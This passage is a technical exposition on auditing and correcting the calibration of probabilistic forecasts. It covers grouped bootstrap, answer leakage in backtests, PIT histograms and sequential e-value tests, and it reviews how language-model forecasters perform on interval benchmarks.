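The usual remedy is to resample whole groups with the bootstrap. In the commodity example, the auditor draws 30 months at random from the 30 in the data, with repeats allowed, and computes the coverage over all the questions in the drawn months. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. With 45 misses, resampling individual questions would give an interval of about 81% to 89%, which excludes the nominal 90%. Resampling months would give about 77% to 93%. The auditor doesn't need to estimate ρ, because drawing whole months keeps correlated results together.

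A question can belong to two groups at once. One about German car exports, for example, belongs to both a country and an industry. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, faced this problem with sports forecasts because every game involves two teams. They drew teams at random within each season and weighted each game by the product of its two teams' draw counts. Among 8,276 basketball games, they found 1.3 percentage points too many severe collapses by teams that had been likely to win, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points. Treating the games as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 0.8 to 1.8 points. The estimate was therefore as precise as one from roughly 2,500 independent games.

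Resampling works only if there are enough groups and they are independent of one another. With five or ten groups, the intervals tend to be too narrow, and with a single group, as in the coin example, the method can't work. Some events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, affect nearly every question in a period, so Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate backtests. In a backtest, a model answers questions about events that have already happened, using only information from before some past date. Both that date and the dates on which the questions resolve must differ between backtests, so that the 2024 election is an unknown event in only one of them.

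### How leaked answers disguise overconfidence

In a backtest, some of the answers may have leaked to the model. If a system's stated standard deviations are 80% of the true ones, its 90% intervals cover about 81% of outcomes. If 30% of the answers have leaked and the system centres its distributions on them, its intervals cover all of those, and total coverage rises to 0.7 × 81% + 30%, or about 87%. The pull width falls from 1.25 to 1.05. If 47% of the answers had leaked, coverage would be 90%.

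The PIT histogram can reveal the problem. If the system states its usual spread even when it knows the answer, as assumed in the table, the PIT values of leaked questions will be about 0.5.

| PIT bins | Share in each bin, no leaks | Share in each bin, 30% leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 and 0.9–1 | 15.3% | 10.7% |
| 0.1–0.2 and 0.8–0.9 | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| 0.2–0.3 and 0.7–0.8 | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.3–0.4 and 0.6–0.7 | 8.2% | 5.8% |
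| 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.6 | 8.0% | 20.6% |

The end bins look nearly right, but the middle two hold 41% of the outcomes. An auditor could compare questions that resolved before the model's release with similar questions that resolved afterwards. Detecting this leak with 80% power would take about 660 questions in each set using coverage, but only about 50 using the share of outcomes in the middle two bins. The spike in the middle bins would disappear if the system narrowed its distributions around the leaked answers, so the auditor should also check for unusually narrow distributions.

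Paleka and colleagues describe several ways that answers leak.

- **Logic.** If someone in 2025 gives a model the 2021 question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer can't be yes, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting data set, and at least 10% in another, were trivial for this kind of reason.
- **Search.** A web page may change without its date changing. One page dated January 2024 mentioned that year's Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October. Rankings can also leak information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article on the Electoral College, which became relevant to that date only when rioters attacked the US Capitol in 2021.
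- **Training data.** A model may know about events after its stated cutoff date. The release date is a safer limit for what its weights can contain.
- **The wording of questions.** News reports mostly describe things that happened, and questions written from them inherit this bias. A small language model from 2021, trained on such questions and given no other information, answered up to 80% of four-choice questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%.

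Question sets built from news articles can also leave out extreme outcomes. News outlets write less about a company after it shuts down, so a question about its later revenue, which would be zero, is unlikely to enter the set. Forecasters would have faced that question beforehand, and many of their intervals would have excluded zero. Leaving out such questions makes narrow distributions look better than they are. The safest rule for a backtest is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the evaluation.

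### Data used twice and shared reference samples

Checking a model on the same outcomes it was fitted to has an effect similar to leakage. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, explain that each outcome shifts its own predictive distribution towards itself, which moves the PIT values towards 1/2. For example, if a model estimates the unknown mean of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation from ten measurements, and allows correctly for its uncertainty about that mean, the pull width on those ten measurements is about 0.90 instead of 1.

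A common solution is to leave out one outcome at a time, fit the model to the others, and compute the PIT value of the outcome left out. In the example, each pull then has a standard deviation of exactly 1. But because each measurement is compared with the average of the other nine, the ten pulls always add up to zero, so a test of the mean pull that assumes independence can never reject the model.

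Tesso and Vehtari show that leave-one-out PIT values are generally dependent, so standard tests tend to reject calibration too rarely. The dependence weakens as the number of observations grows, and is negligible if the model has few effective parameters relative to that number. When it isn't negligible, they compute a p-value pᵢ for each PIT value and average tan(π(½ − pᵢ)). If the model is calibrated, large values of this average are about as likely as under a standard Cauchy distribution, even if the p-values are correlated. In their experiments, the resulting tests had much more power than tests that assume independence.

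Reusing one reference sample for every question, by contrast, makes the calibration curve vary more by chance. Banks often forecast the distribution of tomorrow's profit or loss from a sample of past ones, and the European Central Bank recommends PIT-based checks of their risk models. The simulations in *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) use a reference sample of 252 values, about a year of trading days. Any such sample is somewhat unrepresentative by chance, and ranking all outcomes against it introduces the same error into every PIT value. With m outcomes and n reference values, the chance variation in the curve is proportional to √(1/m + 1/n), rather than √(1/m).

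If m and n are equal, this is 1.41 times the variation that the ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test allows for, and the test's false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 32% in large samples. Lis found that the two-sample version, which allows for chance in both samples, fits this situation almost perfectly. If each outcome has its own independent reference sample, the errors average out and the ordinary test works.

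Many banks instead use a rolling window, ranking each outcome against the previous 252 and then adding it to the window for later ones. This makes the PIT values more evenly spread than independent values would be, so a test that assumes independence can be too lenient. The effect is small when there are only a few outcomes. When there are about as many outcomes as values in the window, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is practically uncorrelated with the one exact PIT values would give.

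### Checking as questions resolve

Forecasting questions resolve over months, and an auditor will want to look at the results along the way. Repeated looks make ordinary p-values unreliable, because each test is another opportunity to get a low p-value by chance. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after each tenth of the questions will wrongly reject about 19% of calibrated systems at some point. If the auditor keeps collecting questions and testing, a false rejection eventually becomes certain.

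An **e-value** is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the system is calibrated. It can be understood as the payoff from betting one unit against calibration. Before each outcome, the auditor guesses how the PIT values are distributed by choosing a probability density g on [0, 1]. The payoff is g(u), where u is the outcome's PIT value. If the system is calibrated, u is uniform, so the expected payoff is ∫ g(u) du = 1 and the auditor can't expect to profit.

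The auditor stakes all the winnings on the next question, so the capital after t questions is the running product

e_t = g₁(u₁) × g₂(u₂) × … × g_t(u_t).

Suppose the auditor suspects overconfidence and uses the U-shaped density g(u) = 1/(π√(u(1 − u))) each time. The PIT value of 0.015 from the silver question multiplies the capital by 2.62. If the next two PIT values are 0.5 and 0.97, they multiply it by 0.64 and 1.87, bringing it to about 3.1.

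If the system is calibrated, the auditor's capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. No bet then has a positive expected profit, so even if the auditor stops as soon as the capital reaches 20, the expected final capital is at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, that expectation would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1. In general, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check the capital after every question and reject calibration as soon as it reaches 20.

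The method's power depends on the bets. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) proposes fitting a beta distribution to all the earlier PIT values and using its density for the next bet. Beta densities can be sloped, U-shaped or hump-shaped, so they adapt to bias and wrong spread. The first ten bets leave the capital unchanged, to give the fit some data. Bets on PIT values of exactly 0 or 1 also leave it unchanged, because multiplying the capital by zero would wipe it out permanently.

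With the best possible bets, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by ∫ π(u) ln π(u) du per question, which is also the possible gain from recalibration. For normal errors, the capital would reach 20 after about 14 questions if the pull width is 1.5, and after about 310 if it is 1.1. Real bets take longer because the auditor has to learn the shape of π. In simulations with 360 outcomes, Arnold and colleagues found that their beta bets detected wrong spread more often than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did, but detected bias less often. The auditor in that comparison could stop at any time, and one who looked only at the final capital would detect fewer faults than with standard tests.

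Multiplying the payoffs is valid only if each PIT value of a calibrated system is uniform whatever the earlier ones were. The coin example violates this condition because the forecasters answer every question before seeing any flips, so the capital could grow without limit against the calibrated forecaster. If the system answers each group of related questions after the previous group has resolved, the auditor can average the payoffs within each group and multiply the averages. An average of e-values is an e-value even if they are correlated, but each group then counts as a single bet.

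Overlapping forecasts need a similar adjustment. A system that predicts inflation 12 months ahead every month makes 11 more forecasts before the first outcome is known. Arnold and colleagues divide such forecasts into 12 separate sequences, one for each calendar month, multiply the payoffs within each sequence and average the 12 results. To be able to stop at any time, the auditor must average the highest capital each sequence has reached and raise the threshold from 20 to 20 × 2.718 × ln 12, or about 135.

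### Faults that changed over time

Arnold and colleagues applied their method to forecasts for 22 German weather stations from 2009 to early 2014. For one-day-ahead wind speed forecasts in Schwerin, the PIT histogram for the whole period was close to flat and the final capital was close to zero. But at the end of 2011 the capital had exceeded 10 million. The probability of this happening with calibrated forecasts is at most 1 in 10 million. The forecasts were biased in one direction until then and in the opposite direction afterwards. The study examined 198 combinations of station, weather variable and forecast horizon, which is too few for the search to explain such a large value.

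For temperatures on the island of Helgoland, the capital grew only in the first half of each year. The forecasts were too low from January to June and fairly well calibrated from July to December. The forecasters had fitted their model separately for April to September and October to March, which didn't match this pattern.

Grob and colleagues used the same approach for inflation forecasts in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. One of their nine models was a dynamic factor model, which condenses many economic series into a few common factors. Its one-month forecasts for the euro area passed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test over the whole period, with a p-value of 0.815. But the capital, after staying near 1 for most of the period, began to rise in late 2022 and reached about 10 million, because the model's distributions were too narrow for the inflation that followed the pandemic.

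The same model's American forecasts had a Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value of 0.97, but the capital reached about 10,000 in the 1990s, when the forecast distributions were too wide. The distributions were too narrow in the early 2000s, and the capital fell because the bets still assumed they were too wide. A fall in capital therefore doesn't show that a system has become calibrated, since it may have developed a different fault.

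Some of the advantage in these comparisons probably comes from the choice of standard test. The main fault in both cases was wrong spread. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test often misses this fault, and Grob and colleagues didn't try a test designed to detect it. Such a test might have detected the euro area fault over the full period, but it would not have identified when the fault began.

At longer horizons, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test sometimes gave stronger evidence of miscalibration than the sequential test. For a simple model that expects American inflation to stay the same, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-values were between 0.001 and 0.005, while the sequential test's e-values provided little evidence. Dividing the forecasts into separate sequences weakens the sequential test. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ignores the overlap between successive forecasts, so its low p-values may exaggerate the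 evidence.

### Forecasts revised before the outcome

A system may also forecast the same outcome repeatedly. If it updates its silver forecast every week for 30 weeks, the auditor gets 30 PIT values but only one outcome. If the correlation between any two of those values is 0.9, the effective sample size is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.9), or about 1.1. The simplest solution is to use one forecast per question, made a fixed time before resolution, such as 30 days.

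Choosing the forecast after the outcome is known would distort the check. In 2019, the Chicago Bulls lost a basketball game after the sports network ESPN had put their chance of winning at 96.9%. It is tempting to conclude that an event with a probability of 3.1% occurred, but the 96.9% is the highest of hundreds of forecasts, picked because the team lost. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner derive how often this should happen. If a team starts with a probability p of winning, a calibrated forecast that moves continuously reaches x with probability p/x, and the team then loses with probability 1 − x. Adding the same calculation for the opponent, which starts at 1 − p, gives

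P(the loser's forecast peaked at x or higher) = (1 − x)/x,

provided that neither team starts above x. The loser should therefore have reached 90% in about 11% of games.

This formula, with an adjustment for lower peaks, turns each game into a single PIT value. The basketball data contained 3.9 million forecasts but only 8,276 such values. A calibrated system should have 5% or less of its values in the top 5% of the scale, because forecasts in practice jump between updates and can miss a peak. The basketball share was 6.3%. For 1,848 American football games the share was 4.5%, and Pipping-Gamón and Wyner found no significant excess of severe collapses.

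An auditor can also compare a forecaster's successive distributions. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) extends auto-calibration to revised forecasts by requiring each distribution to be correct given all the earlier ones. Today's distribution must therefore equal the average of the distributions the forecaster might state tomorrow. To test this, the auditor draws a random value from the later distribution and finds its cumulative probability under the earlier one, which is called a **synthetic PIT value**. Suppose a system states 150 ± 15 million ounces for silver in January and 130 ± 10 in June, both as normal distributions. If the auditor draws 124 from the June distribution, the synthetic PIT value is Φ((124 − 150)/15), or about 0.04.

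If the sequence is auto-calibrated, the synthetic values and the ordinary PIT value of the last forecast are independent and uniform, so standard tests apply. The auditor can also leave out the last value and check the revisions before the question resolves, which helps with questions about the distant future. The check can reveal a forecaster who moves only halfway towards the best estimate at each update, because each revision is then partly predictable from the previous ones, which makes the synthetic values depend on the earlier forecasts. News that affects many questions at once will still make their synthetic values correlated, so the auditor should resample by group here too.

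However, the synthetic values mainly test whether the revisions are consistent with each other and can miss errors that all the forecasts share. Wilkinson and Ferro consider a quantity that is the sum of independent normal steps, revealed one at a time, and a forecaster who believes that each step has twice its true standard deviation. With ten steps, the first synthetic value has a variance of 0.925 on the normal scale instead of 1, while the ordinary PIT value of the last forecast has a variance of only 0.25. The early revisions don't show most of the error because the earlier and later distributions are both too wide. In the extreme case, if a consistent sequence of forecasts about one quantity were compared with the outcome of an unrelated one, only the last value would change.

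## What the checks show about language models that forecast

Language models tend to state intervals that miss too many outcomes. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models on QuantSightBench in April 2026, and every model's 90% intervals covered well under 90% of the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%.

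Chance can't explain the shortfall. If the 1,000 questions are independent, a calibrated model's coverage has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.95 percentage points, so even the best result is more than 11 standard errors below 90%. The evidence is weaker if the questions' answers have shared causes, but the shortfall would be significant at the 5% level even if the questions provided only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The ranking of the models is less certain, because chance could easily produce gaps of one or two points between them.

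Each company's newer models mostly had better coverage than its older ones, so models released since then may do better. But HEP-Ex-Bench tested several newer models on a different task and also found too many errors that were large relative to the stated uncertainty.

The true shortfall may be larger than these figures suggest. The questions came from news articles and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, but at least two of the three printed examples had public answers before then. One was about how much annual climate finance rich countries had promised by 2035, which they had set at $300 billion in November 2024. The other was about the death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash, which had reached its final figure of 260 by July. If 30% of the questions were like this and a model covered all of them, total coverage of 79.1% would mean about 70% coverage on the rest.

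### Searching, reasoning and the requested level

The models saw each question alone, with some background text, or with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. The figures above come from the setting with search. Searching helped weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 74.6% of outcomes with search and between 76% and 78% with only background text, so the extra information did not make them more reliable.

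Qin and Andriushchenko also varied how much reasoning four models did before answering, in the setting with background text.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about two points, so only Opus 4.5's improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain. More reasoning may help some models, but none of the four came near 90%.

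GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their intervals when the prompt asked for 95% instead of 80%, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew with the requested level. When the prompt didn't specify a level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who asks a model for "a plausible range" should therefore not treat the answer as a 90% interval.

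### Which questions the models missed

Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true answer was between 1 and 10. When the true answer was above 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. This breakdown groups questions by outcome, which can make even an ideal forecaster look overconfident on large values.

That effect is probably small here, because the answers differ by many powers of ten and a forecaster usually knows the rough size beforehand. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's estimates have a standard deviation of 2 on a base-10 log scale, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, or a factor of two. Its 90% intervals would still cover about 89% of outcomes two standard deviations above the average. The much larger drop in QuantSightBench suggests that the models really did worse on these questions.

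The breakdown doesn't show why. Questions with large answers may be harder, or the models may confuse thousands with millions. Small whole numbers are also easier to cover with an interval. The Poisson forecast of hurricanes with a mean of 2, for example, has 5% and 95% quantiles of 0 and 5, and the interval from 0 to 5 inclusive contains 98% of outcomes rather than 90%. Grouping the questions by the model's stated median would remove the selection effect, and the auditor could then look at whole-number questions separately.

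The number of searches is a fairer way to group the questions, because it is known before the outcome. Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% on questions with one round of searching to 65% on questions with five. The models evidently searched more when a question was hard, but did not widen their intervals enough to account for the difficulty. Some of the difference may come from pooling the models, if those that search most also have the worst coverage.

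Qin and Andriushchenko also found that the models gave wider intervals when their errors were larger, which they take as a sign that the models partly recognise difficult questions. However, they divided both the width and the error by the true answer, which weakens this evidence. An unexpectedly small answer makes both ratios large, so some positive relationship would appear even if the widths were uninformative.

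### Narrow intervals, biased estimates or wild misses

If errors are normal, coverage of 79.1% could mean that the forecasts are unbiased but their stated standard deviations are too small by a factor of 1.31, or that the standard deviations are right but the forecasts are biased by 0.81 standard deviations. Comparing the outcomes with the medians that the models also stated would distinguish these faults. The table shows how 1,000 outcomes would fall in each case.

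| Position of the outcome | Calibrated | Intervals too narrow | Estimates too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the interval | 50 | 105 | 7 |
| Between the lower bound and the median | 450 | 395 | 202 |
| Between the median and the upper bound | 450 | 395 | 589 |
| Above the interval | 50 | 105 | 202 |

Qin and Andriushchenko don't report these counts. They call the shortfall systematic overconfidence. That is a fair description of what a user experiences, but it doesn't establish that widening the intervals is the best correction.

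A few enormous errors could also be responsible, and the interval scores suggest this. GPT-5.4 had a mean interval score of 7.32 on the logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms, a calibrated forecaster with normal errors would get this score only if the upper bounds of its intervals were more than 300 times the lower bounds, which seems implausible for most news questions. When the true value is outside the interval by a factor of 1,000, the penalty is 20 × ln 1,000 = 138. If this happened on 5% of the questions, it would add 6.9 to the mean score.

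This would also affect how to read individual models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.0% coverage and a relatively poor interval score, and Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that its intervals were wide and still missed. Narrow intervals with a few very distant misses could produce the same two scores. The auditor should report the median width, the size of the misses and the worst answers separately, because if a model confused thousands with millions, a check on units would fix the error without widening the other intervals.

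### Intervals that ignore the requested level

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) covers estimates instead of forecasts. Its benchmark, FermiEval, contains questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. On 500 test questions, the 99% intervals of several small models contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. That is about 175 misses, when a calibrated model would have had about five. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

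Coverage barely changed with the requested confidence level. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals covered 63% of answers, its 95% intervals covered 59% and its 99% intervals covered 64%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a "perception tunnel" limits a model's access to its own uncertainty. Suppose that the model has inferred a suitable distribution, but each answer uses only a randomly placed slice containing a share β of the probability. The model then reports the slice's quantiles as those of the whole distribution, so an interval with nominal level 1 − α contains only β(1 − α) of the probability. With β = 0.65, coverage would be 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, roughly what GPT-4o-mini achieved.

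The model may instead give much the same interval whatever confidence level is requested, a simpler explanation that fits about as well. Asking for 50% intervals would help distinguish the two explanations. With β = 0.65, the tunnel theory predicts coverage of about 33%, while a model whose intervals don't depend on the requested level would still have coverage above 60%.

The theory also implies a correction that doesn't require knowing β. If someone asks the model the same question many times, the slices will fall in different places. The 5% quantile of the lower bounds then approaches the 5% quantile of the full distribution, and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds approaches the full distribution's 95% quantile. This works only if the full distribution is calibrated and the slices are random in the way the theory assumes.

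Epstein and colleagues also estimated GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers while generating text. Intervals built from these probabilities covered 85%, 89% and 90% of answers at the three levels, far better than the intervals the model wrote out. At the 90% level, the intervals were less useful despite their better coverage, and the score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3. At the 99% level, the score improved from 238 to 191.

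### Checks on whole distributions

Intervals give at most a few cells of a PIT histogram. In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, Huang and Wang (2026) computed randomised PIT values for forecasts of daily trouser sales at the clothing company H&M. They described 50 types of customer to GPT-5-mini and asked how likely each type was to buy a product at various prices. They combined the answers into one purchase probability and forecast the number of sales with a binomial distribution, which treats each customer's decision as independent. They fitted the model on 60 products and tested it on 40 others.

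The largest gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal averaged 0.32 over ten random splits of the products. Each test set had several thousand records, so chance would produce a gap of only about 0.02 if the records were independent. Even if each product counted as one record, a gap above 0.21 would be significant at the 5% level. The simulator's distributions were clearly miscalibrated, although Huang and Wang describe it as "reasonably well aligned with the observed data".

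A single distance doesn't show how forecasts are miscalibrated. For normal forecasts, a distance of 0.32 could come from a bias of about 0.8 stated standard deviations, or from stated standard deviations that are too small by a factor of five.

The language model may not be the main cause of the miscalibration. It supplied purchase probabilities, while the binomial formula determined how much sales would vary around their average. A similar simulator that used numerical summaries of the product descriptions and images instead of GPT-5-mini had the same gap of 0.32. When Huang and Wang adjusted the language model's probabilities, the mean CRPS improved from 1.00 to 0.94, but the gap shrank only to 0.30. If the problem is that customers don't decide independently, for example because a promotion attracts many of them on the same day, adjusting individual probabilities can't fix it.

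The forecasting platform Metaculus has more suitable data, because bots in its tournaments submit whole distributions for numerical questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, a team of the best bots scored an average of 3.47 points higher than a team of professional forecasters on 21 numerical questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored 23.2 points lower than the professionals. The sample is small. Metaculus gives no confidence interval for the numerical questions and advises readers not to give the comparison much credence.

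The result only compares the two teams' accuracy, so both could have been overconfident. It is also weak evidence about individual bots, since Metaculus averages the team members' distributions. Suppose ten bots each state a standard deviation of 1, but their means vary with a standard deviation of 0.75. The average of their distributions has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. The team's forecast can therefore be calibrated even when each bot is overconfident, because disagreement between the bots widens the average.

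PIT values from the stored distributions would be a better check, but 21 questions are too few. If errors are normal, a test on that many questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a pull width of about 1.5, and a lower chance of detecting smaller faults. Pooling several tournaments would help if the auditor kept different versions of the bots apart. The auditor would also need to know how each bot constructs its distribution. Metaculus reports in a review of its tournaments that several successful bot makers were dissatisfied with the standard code for numerical questions, and that one did better after asking models for a mean and standard deviation instead of percentiles. It also mentions a bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a units error.

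In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the distributions by changing how models use evidence. The model judges each piece of evidence separately, instead of reading it all and making a forecast, and a formula combines these judgements with a starting estimate. On numerical questions, a normalised version of the CRPS improved for all five models tested. It fell from 0.54 to 0.02 for GPT-5.4-mini but only from 0.259 to 0.258 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

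The score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better calibration. The starting estimate uses historical data where possible, which can make forecasts more accurate. The method also discards evidence that implies a value more than four standard deviations from a starting estimate based on such data, partly to catch unit errors. Chen and colleagues report that expected calibration error fell from 0.184 to 0.088 for one model, but that result is for questions with a fixed list of answers.

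### Using past PIT values to correct new forecasts

Once an auditor has found miscalibration, the same PIT values can help to correct it. If Ĝ is the calibration curve of the past PIT values, the corrected distribution for a new question is

F̃(y) = Ĝ(F(y)).

This is the Cal-PIT correction with one curve for all questions. It works if new PIT values follow the same distribution as past ones.

Suppose a system's stated standard deviations are two-thirds of the true ones and its errors are normal. On past questions, about 5% of its PIT values were below 0.007 and 5% were above 0.993. To get a corrected 90% interval for a new question, the auditor uses the stated 0.7% and 99.3% quantiles as the endpoints. If the new forecast has a mean of 150 million ounces of silver and a stated standard deviation of 15 million, the interval widens from 125–175 million to 113–187 million. The outcome was 117.6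 million, which had a stated PIT value of 0.015. About 7.5% of past PIT values were at or below 0.015, so the corrected PIT value is 0.075 and the outcome is inside the new interval.

The corrected interval is 50% wider, but the loss of sharpness is worthwhile. If the true standard deviation is 22.5 million ounces, the correction lowers the expected interval score from 111 million to 93 million, and lower scores are better.

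The auditor must test the correction on new questions, because on the questions used to estimate it, the corrected PIT histogram is flat by construction, whatever was wrong with the system. If the auditor estimates the correction from 200 independent questions and tests it on another 200, the measured coverage of the corrected 90% intervals will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points. An ordinary coverage test uses a standard deviation of only 2.1 points because, as with a shared reference sample, it leaves out the chance variation in the first set. The test questions should also come from a later period, so that one event does not affect both sets.

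The map is least reliable in the tails. With 200 past questions, the corrected 5% quantile depends on about ten outcomes, and the corrected 0.5% quantile depends on one. The auditor can instead fit a smooth curve with a few parameters, as forecasters often do for yes/no questions. **Platt scaling** replaces a probability p by

σ(a + b ln(p/(1 − p))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the auditor fits a and b to past questions. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, a forecast of 95% becomes 91%. Metaculus found that this method improved its bots' Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones.

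### Conformal adjustment

The PIT correction in the silver example needs the stated 0.7% quantile, which a system that gives only a 90% interval doesn't state. **Conformal adjustment** avoids the problem by moving the bounds themselves. For each past question with bounds L and U, Epstein and colleagues compute how far the answer y lies outside the interval:

s = max(L − y, y − U).

A question's score is negative if the answer lies inside the interval. The method sorts the scores of n past questions from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. It then subtracts this score from the lower bound of each new interval and adds it to the upper bound. If past and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a new interval contains the answer with probability at least 1 − α.

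Epstein and colleagues estimated the adjustment on 500 questions and tested it on another 500. Coverage moved close to the nominal level for all the models. The average interval scores, measured in powers of ten, also improved.

| Nominal level | Original score | Score after adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

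These scores include a penalty for the extra width, so the adjustment was worthwhile on average. But the 99% adjustment depends on the fifth-largest score among the 500 past questions, and an adjustment to 99.8% depends on the largest. A single badly worded question or wrong answer could change every interval.

Every interval also moves by the same amount. This makes sense for FermiEval, where all answers are powers of ten, but not for a set that mixes ounces of silver with percentages. The auditor could apply the method to logarithms, or measure each miss in multiples of the interval's width.

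Coverage may be correct on average but differ widely between groups of questions. Suppose half of a question set needs one round of searching and half needs five, with coverage of 86% and 65% as in QuantSightBench. If the errors are unbiased and normal, stretching all intervals by a factor of 1.47 would bring average coverage to 90%, but coverage would be 97% on the easier questions and 83% on the harder ones. Adjusting each group separately would fix this, but each adjustment would be based on fewer past questions.

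### Correcting quantiles as outcomes arrive

A fixed correction goes out of date when the system or the world changes. Ding and colleagues therefore developed MultiQT, which updates the correction after each outcome. Suppose it tracks the 95% quantile with a step size of 10 million ounces. MultiQT raises the correction by 9.5 million ounces if the outcome is above the quantile and lowers it by 0.5 million otherwise. One rise balances 19 falls, so the correction stops drifting when 5% of outcomes are above the quantile.

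In general, let θ_t be the correction to the α quantile at step t, η the step size, and c_t a variable that equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the corrected quantile and 0 otherwise. The update is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η(c_t − α).

Adding up T updates and rearranging gives

(average of c_t) − α = (θ₁ − θ_{T+1}) / (ηT).

As long as the correction grows more slowly than T, the right-hand side approaches zero and the long-run coverage matches the target, even if the pattern of outcomes changes over time.

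Correcting each quantile separately often puts them in the wrong order. On COVID-19 death forecasts, this happened at 87% of time steps. MultiQT keeps these separately corrected quantiles unpublished and publishes the closest set that is in the right order. It then updates each correction according to whether the published quantile covered the outcome, because updating according to the unpublished quantiles can leave the published ones permanently miscalibrated.

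Ding and colleagues tested MultiQT on weekly COVID-19 death forecasts by 15 teams for 50 US states, and on forecasts for 490 wind and solar sites in Texas. The average calibration error fell for every COVID-19 team and was close to zero for most of them. The quantile loss, a proper score that also penalises wide distributions, stayed about the same or improved slightly. It generally improved a lot for the solar forecasts, which had been very badly calibrated. The corrections therefore seem to have done little harm to overall accuracy.

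These were not language models. The method suits a language model that forecasts the same series every week, but a mixed set of questions would need a common scale, and questions that take months to resolve would delay the updates. Ding and colleagues provide a version for delayed outcomes, but its guarantee weakens as the delay grows.

A flat PIT histogram after this kind of correction is weak evidence of good forecasting. The correction would eventually achieve the right coverage even if the original forecast were always zero, as long as the outcomes stayed within some limit. It may also alternate between periods of wide and narrow intervals. The auditor should therefore compare the scores of the corrected and uncorrected forecasts and check whether recent misses predict new ones.

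### Training on the whole distribution

All these corrections leave the language model unchanged. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their interval score as a reward in training. Park, Chae and colleagues tried a similar idea with the CRPS in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026). Their model answers each question 12 times, and the reward for each answer is how much it improves the score of the whole group.

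For example, suppose the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. A reward based on squared error gives 8 the lowest score, which encourages the model to give nearly the same number every time. The group's CRPS is 0.89. Without the 8 it would be 1.25, because both remaining answers would be too low, and without the 3 it would be 1.00. Each answer's reward is the amount the CRPS would rise without it, so 8 gets 0.36 and 3 gets only 0.11.

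Park and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five data sets, two about code performance and three about molecular properties. They compared their reward with a squared-error reward and with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct numbers. After they rescaled the variances for all three methods, the coverage of 90% intervals differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points with their reward, 15 with fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so an average error of 42 points means the intervals were much too narrow.

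Much of the calibration comes from the rescaling. If a model's samples are calibrated, the root-mean-square error of their average should be about the same as their standard deviation. The table gives the ratio of this error to the standard deviation for the molecular data, calculated from the published figures before rescaling.

| Property | Fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | CRPS reward |
|---|---|---|---|
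| Solubility in water | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Hydration energy | 8.7 | 14 | 7.6 |
| Lipophilicity | 3.7 | 15 | 6.1 |

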